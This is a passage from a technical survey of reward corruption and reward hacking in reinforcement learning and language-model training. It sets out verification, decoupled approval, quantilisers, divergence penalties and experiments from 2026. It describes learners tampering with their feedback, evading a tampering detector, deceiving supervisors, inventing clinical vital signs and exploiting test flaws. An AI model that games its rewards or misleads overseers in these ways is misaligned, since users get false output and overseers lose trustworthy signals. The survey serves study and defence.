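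### Paying for true rewards

The most direct remedy is to check some of the rewards. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study a bandit learner that can observe the true reward, plus noise, in any round it chooses. They prove that about log T verified rewards are enough for regret of order log T over T rounds, no matter how much strong corruption affects the other rewards. No algorithm can achieve that regret if the number of verified rewards grows more slowly than log T.

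The number of verified rewards needed depends on the gaps between actions. Over a million rounds, log T/Δ² is about 40 for actions 1 and 3 of the three-action example and about 350 for actions 1 and 2. Ignoring constants, a few hundred verified rewards are thus enough to distinguish actions that a million unverified rewards cannot. For a learner that can verify at most B rewards, Rangi and colleagues prove that regret under weak corruption is at most of order C∞ or T/√B, whichever is smaller. With B = 10,000 and a million rounds, this bound is at most about 10,000 however large C∞ is, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

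Moya and colleagues tested a similar remedy on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but began wrongly, so the model could pass by copying it. After training with GRPO, the model passed on 99.4 percent of new prompts but was correct on only 2.2 percent. When an audit revealed whether accepted responses were correct, the model reached 97.2 percent correct, and auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2 percent.

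The method changes the model's parameters in a direction that makes the wrong responses the audits found less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so the correct ones gain whatever probability the wrong ones lose. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every wrong response the policy produces and the verifier accepts. Covering a quarter of them was probably enough in the experiment because they were so similar.

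Both remedies assume that a check reveals the true reward. If a capable learner finds outputs that also fool the auditor, the auditor will label them correct, and training will not discourage them.

### Observing a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt, no other observation can contradict the false reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner in state s observes the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, or nothing if s′ cannot be observed from s. Whether an observed reward is corrupt then depends on the state from which the learner observes it. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

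If at most q states are corrupt, the learner can determine the true reward of s′ in either of two cases:

- it can observe s′ from at least one state that is known to be safe, or
- it can observe s′ from more than 2q states.

In the second case, the learner takes a majority vote. With q = 3 and seven vantage points, at most three observations are false, and the other four or more agree on the true value. If one of the two conditions holds for every state, random exploration reveals all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and the Bayesian learner's average regret goes to zero. The proof's bound on that time can be large. It is about 20 million steps with ten states, two actions and at most five steps on average between any two states.

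Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and rewards of either 0 or 1. Suppose the learner can observe both states' rewards from either state, and both times sees 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. If either value were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values are true. An ordinary learner observes each state's reward only from that state, so if it sees the same values, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

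Two vantage points are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the learner could not tell which was right, so the general condition requires more than 2q. The ordinary learner's uncertainty is also harmless in this example, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three cases. The learner could choose the wrong state only if both rewards were false, just as the ten-state example needed two corrupt states.

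Some sources of feedback satisfy the condition better than others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the learner is back in a secure laboratory. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner infers the true reward from a person's actions, which mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the only informative observations come from a state where the learner misperceives what the person does. Because the learner believes corruption is unlikely, it concludes that the person likes that state, and it stays there.

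The theorem assumes that at most q vantage points are corrupt and that the learner cannot add to them. But a capable learner might deceive the supervisor or alter a record that all the observations rely on. Every vantage point would then give the same false value, and a majority vote would select it. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner's actions can influence the corruption function. Decoupling also does not correct a judgment that is wrong from every vantage point. For example, the CoastRunners scoring rule gives the lagoon the same false value wherever the boat is.

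### Separating the question from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to learners that can tamper with their own feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its later consequences, so the learner only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step. In each state, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a score on the other, and the score changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

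Suppose the learner can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the learner receives. If it always asks for the score of the action it just took, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and tampers 10 percent of the time, the extra 10 points raise the average score of both actions by 1. Working then averages 2 and tampering averages 1, which preserves the true difference of 1.

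Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient methods. The expected update is the average of

(true score of k + offset) × gradient of log π(k),

where k is the action the learner asks about and π(k) is its probability. The offset depends on the action taken, which is independent of k, so its contribution is the average offset times the average gradient of log π(k). The second factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

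In experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D room collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks encoded its feedback, so the agent could tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
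| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows are for policy gradients. Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which gives the learner no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. The supervisor's scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not test what happens when the supervisor approves something by mistake. The detector caught every case when tested on an ordinary learner, but a learner trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded it in 46 percent of episodes.

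The proof requires tampering to add the same offset whichever action the learner asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, since an action might persuade the supervisor that the action itself is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 points, but only to scores for tampering. If the learner tampers with probability p, the average score for tampering is 10p, so training makes tampering more likely when p is above 10 percent and less likely when it is below. If a capable learner finds a more persuasive action, worth 1,000 points, it needs to take that action only 0.1 percent of the time for training to reinforce it.

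Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study approval without decoupling in multi-step tasks. In one task, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewrite. By construction, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite, whereas optimising each step separately did not. The hints returned when the researchers had a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting score as approval for the first step. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible in advance, so the learner may miss good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues also note that their method does not prevent hacks that take a single step, and that the learner still has an incentive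 to mislead the overseer about that step.

### Corruption that neighbouring states reveal

A false reward may stand out if similar states have similar true rewards. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the distance between any two states is known and that, as in a Lipschitz bandit, their true rewards differ by no more than that distance. They also assume that a corrupt state violates this condition more strongly when compared with the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state does when compared with all states.

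Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they violate the condition and removes the worst first, until no violations remain. Suppose five states lie in a row, 0.1 apart, with observed rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The last state conflicts with the other four, which don't conflict with each other, so the algorithm removes the last state. It then gives that state the lowest reward consistent with its neighbours' rewards, which is 0.4. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states, and that the learner finds an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids those states.

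In two 5-by-5 gridworlds, their learner reached the best possible true return of 64, compared with 48 for a learner that treated the observed rewards as true. It needed about twice as many episodes as a learner that was given the true rewards. In one of the grids, every optimal route passed through corrupt states, so the method can work even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that corruption is visible. Only this assumption rules out a mirror world, where all the rewards can be false yet just as smooth as the true ones. Observed rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the same five states would raise no suspicion even if every true reward were 0.5. A capable learner that searches widely could find such a gradual slope and follow it to the highest observed reward. The designer also has to know a distance for which the true reward is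 smooth, which is difficult if changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Repairing a proxy with preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* learns a correction to add to a proxy reward written by a person. In each iteration, the learner optimises the current reward, and a person compares the resulting trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. The method then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far. It discourages changes where the original proxy and the person rank a pair of trajectories the same way. Where the rankings differ, it favours lowering the reward of the trajectory the person ranked worse, since most known cases of reward hacking involve overstated rewards.

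The paper proves regret of order d√T for a version with extra exploration, assuming that transitions are known and a trajectory's return is linear in d known features. It also assumes that the person's choices follow a standard model, in which they choose the better trajectory more often when the difference in return is larger. The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return and is about 22,000 when that return is 10. An earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy has the same rate, so the theorem does not show that starting from a proxy helps.

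The experiments provide that evidence, but they test a version without the extra exploration, and the regret bound does not cover this version. A separate theorem guarantees that once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, if the preferences are noise-free and reflect true regret.

The researchers tested the method on four problems with known reward hacks. In one, a proxy for traffic flow rewards average speed, and self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp to stop others merging. In another, a proxy for insulin treatment puts too much weight on cost, and the policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy in all four problems, and the method matched or outperformed every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. However, the preferences came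 from simulated people and were based on the true reward. On the insulin problem, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the true outcome worse, probably because the policy began to behave in ways the comparisons had not covered.

The method relies on people preferring the trajectory that is truly better. If a capable learner finds behaviour that looks good to people and also scores well on the proxy, their preferences will agree with the false reward, and the method will then discourage a correction.

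## Limiting the optimisation of a flawed reward

Labels, audits and smoothness assumptions add information about the true reward. A designer can instead accept the proxy reward as it is and limit how far the learner moves from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. This limit replaces a corruption budget. The grader may overrate some outputs by any amount, as long as the base policy rarely produces them and training cannot make them much more common. The guarantees bound the average loss per output. That loss does not shrink with more rounds while the grader's errors stay the same, so total regret can still grow linearly in T.

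### Drawing at random from the best-scoring outputs

A quantiliser ranks the outputs of a trusted base policy by observed reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, each output in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the quantiliser never produces the rest. In general, the probability of any set of outputs rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If the base policy produces harmful outputs 0.1 percent of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most 1 percent of the time, even if all of them receive the highest possible observed reward.

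Suppose a base policy in the three-action example plays action 1 in 30 percent of rounds, action 2 in 69 percent and the exploitable action 3 in 1 percent.

| Policy | Share of action 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0.556 |
| Top 31 percent | 3.2% | 0.681 |
| Top 10 percent | 10% | 0.640 |
| Top 1 percent | 100% | 0.100 |

Some selection helps because it removes the mediocre action 2. Further selection only replaces action 1 with action 3. To choose q well, the designer needs an upper limit on how often the base policy produces harmful outputs, and cannot get one from the observed rewards.

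Everitt and colleagues apply quantilisation to the problem in which two corrupt states were enough to defeat a Bayesian learner. Their quantiliser visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that at most k of the n states are corrupt. By assumption, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so there are about (1 − δ)n good candidates or more, and at most k impostors whose true reward may be zero. The learner therefore earns at least δ per step with probability at least 1 − k/((1 − δ)n). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/n), which limits the long-run loss per step to

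1 − (1 − √(k/n))².

With two corrupt states among 1,000, the regret bound is about 0.09, whereas the Bayesian learner's regret can reach 0.999. With two among ten, the bound is about 0.69. The designer has to know the fraction of corrupt states, k/n, to set the threshold, and the bound is useful only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

The random choice has to be between outcomes, not actions. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An ε-greedy learner still spends almost all its time in the corrupt state, while the quantiliser picks each state half the time.

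Everitt and colleagues also ran experiments on a 5-by-5 grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and every other tile gave 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged a true reward of about 0.01 over a million steps, while quantilisers with three thresholds averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. Choosing uniformly among the corrupt tile and the four goal tiles would give a similar average, 0.72. With one goal tile, a uniform choice between it and the corrupt tile would give 0.45, but the quantilisers got only 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. Most tiles in these grids have a low reward, so the theorem's assumption about good states does not hold.

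In most tasks, an agent cannot stay in one good state. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is often weak, and they consider it impractical because it has to evaluate every policy.

### Training as an exponential tilt

Language-model training usually charges for distance from the base model instead of imposing a fixed cut-off. The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Training maximises

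average reward − KL divergence/β,

where a larger β means a smaller penalty and more optimisation pressure. If π(x) is the base model's probability for output x and j(x) is the proxy reward, the exact solution is the exponential tilt

π_j(x) = π(x)·exp(β·j(x)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

An output that scores one point higher than another therefore gains a factor of e^β relative to it, about 148 for β = 5 and 22,000 for β = 10.

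Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the regret of such a tilt. They compare it with the tilt the same training would have produced from the true reward h, and they include the KL penalty in the value of both. For any distribution over outputs that the designer uses to measure the proxy's error,

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × error variance.

The error variance is the variance of h − j on the measuring distribution, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. Coverage is the largest ratio, over all outputs and all tilts between π_j and π_h, of the tilt's probability for an output to the measuring distribution's probability for it.

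The proof changes the reward gradually from j to h, using the mixture (1 − t)j + t·h as t goes from 0 to 1. The regret equals the KL divergence of π_j from π_h, divided by β. Expanding this divergence along the path gives

regret = β × integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − t) × (variance of h − j under the tilt at t).

Each of these variances is at most the coverage times the variance on the measuring distribution. The integral of 1 − t is 1/2, which gives the bound.

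Their stylised model shows why the coverage factor is necessary. The base model produces a good output 99 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent of the time. The good output has a true reward of 0, and the grader scores it correctly. The bad output has a true reward of −1, but the grader gives it γ = 1. The grader's error on bad outputs is therefore 2, and its average squared error on base samples is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The table reports coverage and error variance measured on the base model.

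| β | Share of bad outputs after training | Average squared error on base samples | Coverage | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.04 | 60 | 5.9 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.04 | 99.6 | 19.7 | 1.45 |

A designer who tests the grader only on base samples gets the same 0.04 in every row, although the trained model goes from almost always good to almost always bad. The bound is several times too high, but it rises with the damage. The KL penalty offers little protection here because raising an output's probability from 1 percent to 100 percent adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence.

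### Finding the errors that training will exploit

The designer can use a few expensive labels to correct the grader before training, but the result depends on which outputs are labelled. Suppose 100 different bad outputs share the 1 percent equally, and each label corrects the score of only the output it describes. Finding all 100 then takes about 52,000 samples from the base model on average, because 99 percent of samples are good outputs that the grader already scores correctly. If even one bad output is left uncorrected, its probability rises from 0.0001 in the base model to 69 percent in the trained model at β = 10.

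Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore look for the labelling distribution with the best worst-case coverage. They assume limits on the standard deviation and range of the difference between the current grader and both the true reward and the corrected grader. For each output, they calculate the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within those limits. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the envelope distribution. This distribution minimises the largest ratio between the highest probability training could give an output and the probability that the designer samples it, because it makes that ratio the same for every output.

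The envelope can be calculated from the probabilities of a model trained on the uncorrected grader, and it gives more weight to unlikely outputs than that model does. In the stylised model with a single bad output, β = 5 and a range limit of 2, about half of the envelope's samples are the bad output, compared with 1 in 100 from the base model. With 100 bad outputs, about 1,540 envelope samples are enough to find them all with 95 percent probability. Finding all K bad outputs takes at least on the order of K·log K samples from any labelling distribution, and the envelope achieves this order.

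Labelling the outputs of the model trained on the uncorrected grader works when the grader overrates a few rare outputs by the same amount, as Dandapanthula and colleagues confirmed in both of their main experiments. But if the grader underrates typical good outputs, training moves the model away from them, and its samples no longer reveal the error. Samples from the base model would reveal that error but miss overrated rare outputs. The envelope covers both cases, and it also did better than the trained model's samples when the grader overrated several rare outputs by different amounts.

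One experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A second model graded the notes for completeness, and this grading rewarded invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and supplied the "true" quality scores. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the grading instructions to fix the grader's disagreements with those labels, and then trained the note-writing model against the revised grader.

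| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The 95 percent interval for the difference in quality between the two trained models was 0.049 to 0.150. Labelling envelope samples prevented the damage but improved the notes very little over the untrained model.

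In the second experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, which made it possible to calculate the tilt exactly. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time before training, and a tilt with β = 4 against the original grader raised this to 37.7 percent. With 256 labels from the base model, the error rate was still above 33 percent, whereas 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1 percent. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 samples from the base model.

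The designer has to choose the two distance limits in advance, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the designer usually cannot verify that the true reward lies within them. In their numerical simulations, they set the limits using the true reward. Sampling can also take a lot of computation, because the simplest method draws from the model trained on the uncorrected grader and keeps only some of the samples. In the clinical-note experiment, the researchers set the range limit so that the method kept 80 percent of samples, but in one simulated case with five possible outputs, the method needed an expected 240,000 draws per sample kept. A second method trains a model to produce envelope samples directly. It worked in small problems where the researchers could list every output, but they have not yet shown that it works for full language models.

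### Best-of-n and the cost of more samples

A policy can also over-optimise a grader without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. In the stylised model, this method returns a bad output whenever at least one of the n samples is bad, which happens with a probability of about 10 percent for n = 10, 63 percent for n = 100 and 99 percent for n = 500.

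In general, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, the same limit as for a quantiliser with q = 1/n. If e² is the grader's average squared error on base samples, the average squared error on the selected outputs is therefore at most n·e², and the average size of the error is at most e√n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this kind of argument to compare best-of-n with any other policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order

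A/n + e√n

up to logarithms, once n is large enough compared with A. Here A is the average coverage of the comparison policy, meaning how many times more likely its outputs are under that policy than under the base model, on average. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second rises because it is also more likely to include an overrated one.

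Best-of-n can actually incur the rising term. For any n above a constant, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which its regret is at least of order e√n, up to logarithms, even though a good comparison policy has low average coverage. More computation can therefore make the results worse when the grader's error is fixed. The best n is of order (A/e)^(2/3), so the designer must know both the coverage and the error to calculate it. Even with this n, the regret can be of order e^(2/3), which is about 0.046 for e = 0.01, whereas the lower bound for all methods is √A·e/4.

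A flawed grader does not always cause such a decline. For example, adding the same bonus to every score changes no decision. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Huang and colleagues propose a method whose guarantee holds however many samples it draws. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each output's probability. An output's probability then grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with its score above a threshold. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of bad outputs in the stylised model rises to about 11 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for a KL penalty with the same weight (β = 10). With the best weight, e/√A, regret is of order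 √A·e, which matches the lower bound. Setting this weight again requires knowing the error and the coverage, but a poor choice does not make regret grow without limit as n increases.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and the χ² method with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, using up to 8,192 samples per question. On school mathematics problems, with the weakest of four graders, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest grader, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the χ² method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each case.

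*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) limits best-of-n by adding random noise to the scores before picking the highest. With a suitable kind of noise and many samples, this is the same as drawing from an exponential tilt whose β is 1 divided by the noise scale. If the grader's errors are normally distributed, the average error of the selected output levels off at the error variance divided by the noise scale. For a variance of 0.04 and β = 10, that is 0.4. In the stylised model, with the same variance and β, the average error reaches 2 because the errors are rare and large. The regret guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors, and the best noise scale depends on the same unknown coverage.

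### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. In the paper's terms, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

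They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² is the average of (new frequency/base frequency − 1) over the state-action pairs the new policy visits. A policy is certain to improve on the base policy if its gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty for moving away from that policy.

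The three-action example fits this definition. Under the base policy, which plays the actions in 30, 69 and 1 percent of rounds, the observed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.48. Drawing from the top 31 percent gives a proxy gain of 1.34 standard deviations and a penalty of 1.31, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.006 in true reward. The actual gain is 0.125. A policy that always plays action 3 has a proxy gain of 5.7 but a penalty of 8.7, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

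The bound measures changes in the whole distribution of visited states and actions, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the choice of action in each state. Small changes in action can add up over many steps. In the insulin problem, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. If an action becomes 1,000 times as likely, its term in the average is about 7 (log 1,000) for KL and about 1,000 for χ².

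The table gives median true rewards from three of their five problems. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on action choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
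| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, training did far worse than the base policy in all three problems. For insulin, the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement, while the ordinary KL penalty achieved none. For a language model that gives a single response, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, and the results were close. Each penalised result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not identify without access to the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on the correlation r, so the designer has to know r as well as have a suitable base policy.

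Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For a given policy, they find this worst reward exactly. The guaranteed gain, again in standard deviations, is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the three-action example, this again guarantees about 0.006 for the top 31 percent. In training, however, the penalty now depends on the proxy gain as well as on distance, and is stronger relative to the reward when r is small. Across five environments, policies trained this way had higher worst-case returns than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The designer still has to supply r. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay out of states the base policy never visits, because a correlation measured under the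 base policy gives no information about those states, and the worst possible reward there is arbitrarily low.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A designer who trains a grader on human comparisons has to decide how the limit on optimisation should grow with the amount of data. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had found that true reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declines, but did not give a clear rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. After m comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most B, no method can improve the average true reward by more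 than

σ·√(2·min(B, log(1 + 2pm))).

The limit from B holds because a small change in the model's probabilities can shift the average of a normal variable by only a limited amount. The limit from m holds because m comparisons involve at most 2m responses. The learner knows nothing about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pm relevant responses it has data on. The highest of N normal draws is typically about σ·√(2 log N) above the mean. A suitable set of comparisons achieves the same order. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pm).

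Under this rule, adding data improves results slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the upper limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and much smaller graders trained on its comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward, and recorded that peak. Finding it required access to the true reward. A curve of the form a + b·√(log m) explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks. Growth in proportion to m or √m fitted much worse, but log m fitted almost as well as √(log m) in most cases, and slightly better for the smallest grader with noisy labels. The experiments therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

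To apply the rule, the designer needs to know p, which measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The model also leaves out systematic errors. Its grader assigns each response the average true reward implied by the data, so optimising it never lowers true reward on average. This does not hold for exploitable outputs. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the rule would allow a KL divergence of about 12.6, enough for the trained model to always produce an output that the base model produces once in 300,000 samples.

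## Observed reward hacking set against the assumptions

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about where and how often rewards go wrong. Several experiments from 2026 can be used to check these assumptions. In each, researchers trained language models on a proxy reward and tracked a separate measure of true reward that the training did not use. Gao and colleagues had observed true reward rise and then fall in 2023, and the newer experiments also measure when hacking begins, how much harm it does and how well repairs work. Their models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial systems.

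### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another language model, the grader, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models applied the same rubrics to the same answers, and its verdicts served as a proxy for the true reward. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92 percent of each.

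Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose almost to the end while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed similar increases in false credits under the weak grader. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

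*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar rise and then decline in quality, as measured by a stronger grader. A constant bias in the training grader would not produce this pattern.

The strong grader solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent penalised mistakes or other faults. Even a grader that applied these rubrics perfectly would still have encouraged long answers with too many claims.

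### When hacking begins and how far it spreads

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The proxy reward is 1 if the answer passes a set of tests, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. Both rewards are exact. A flaw in the set-up lets a model pass the tests without a correct answer. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the flaw.

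The researchers then fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which exploited the flaw. Two larger models that had not hacked before began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training. One of them reached 96.3 percent in the final test, so at most 3.7 percent of its answers were correct. When the researchers removed the false solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and true reward rose to about 0.78. The false solutions had therefore lowered this model's true reward by about 0.74 per answer. Another model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly hacked even after the contaminated fine-tuning.

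The training procedure also affects when reward hacking sets in. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs exploit a flaw. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. For the same starting model, onset came earlier when the learner drew more samples per problem, and it also tended to come earlier when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. Four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orderings.

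Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced errors of a known size by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Onset is the step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

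| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
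| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature had been more common in successful answers, probably because training reinforced it along with those answers. Self-praise appeared last in both tasks but did the most damage. The model never exploited the bonus in two further runs, one rewarding tone in the instruction task and the other rewarding format in the medical task.

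### Testing the assumptions

The table compares this evidence with seven assumptions behind the regret bounds. In the last column, "inapplicable" means that a theorem's conditions don't describe the problem.

| Assumption | Supported by the evidence? | Effect on the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Total corruption grows more slowly than T | Only in runs where hacking never takes hold | Vacuous in the others |
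| The error in each round is bounded | Yes | Valid, but too pessimistic or vacuous |
| There are few actions, or their structure is known | No, although the errors fall into few types | Vacuous for separate actions, inapplicable for linear ones |
| True reward is fixed | Yes, in these experiments | Inapplicable where it changes |
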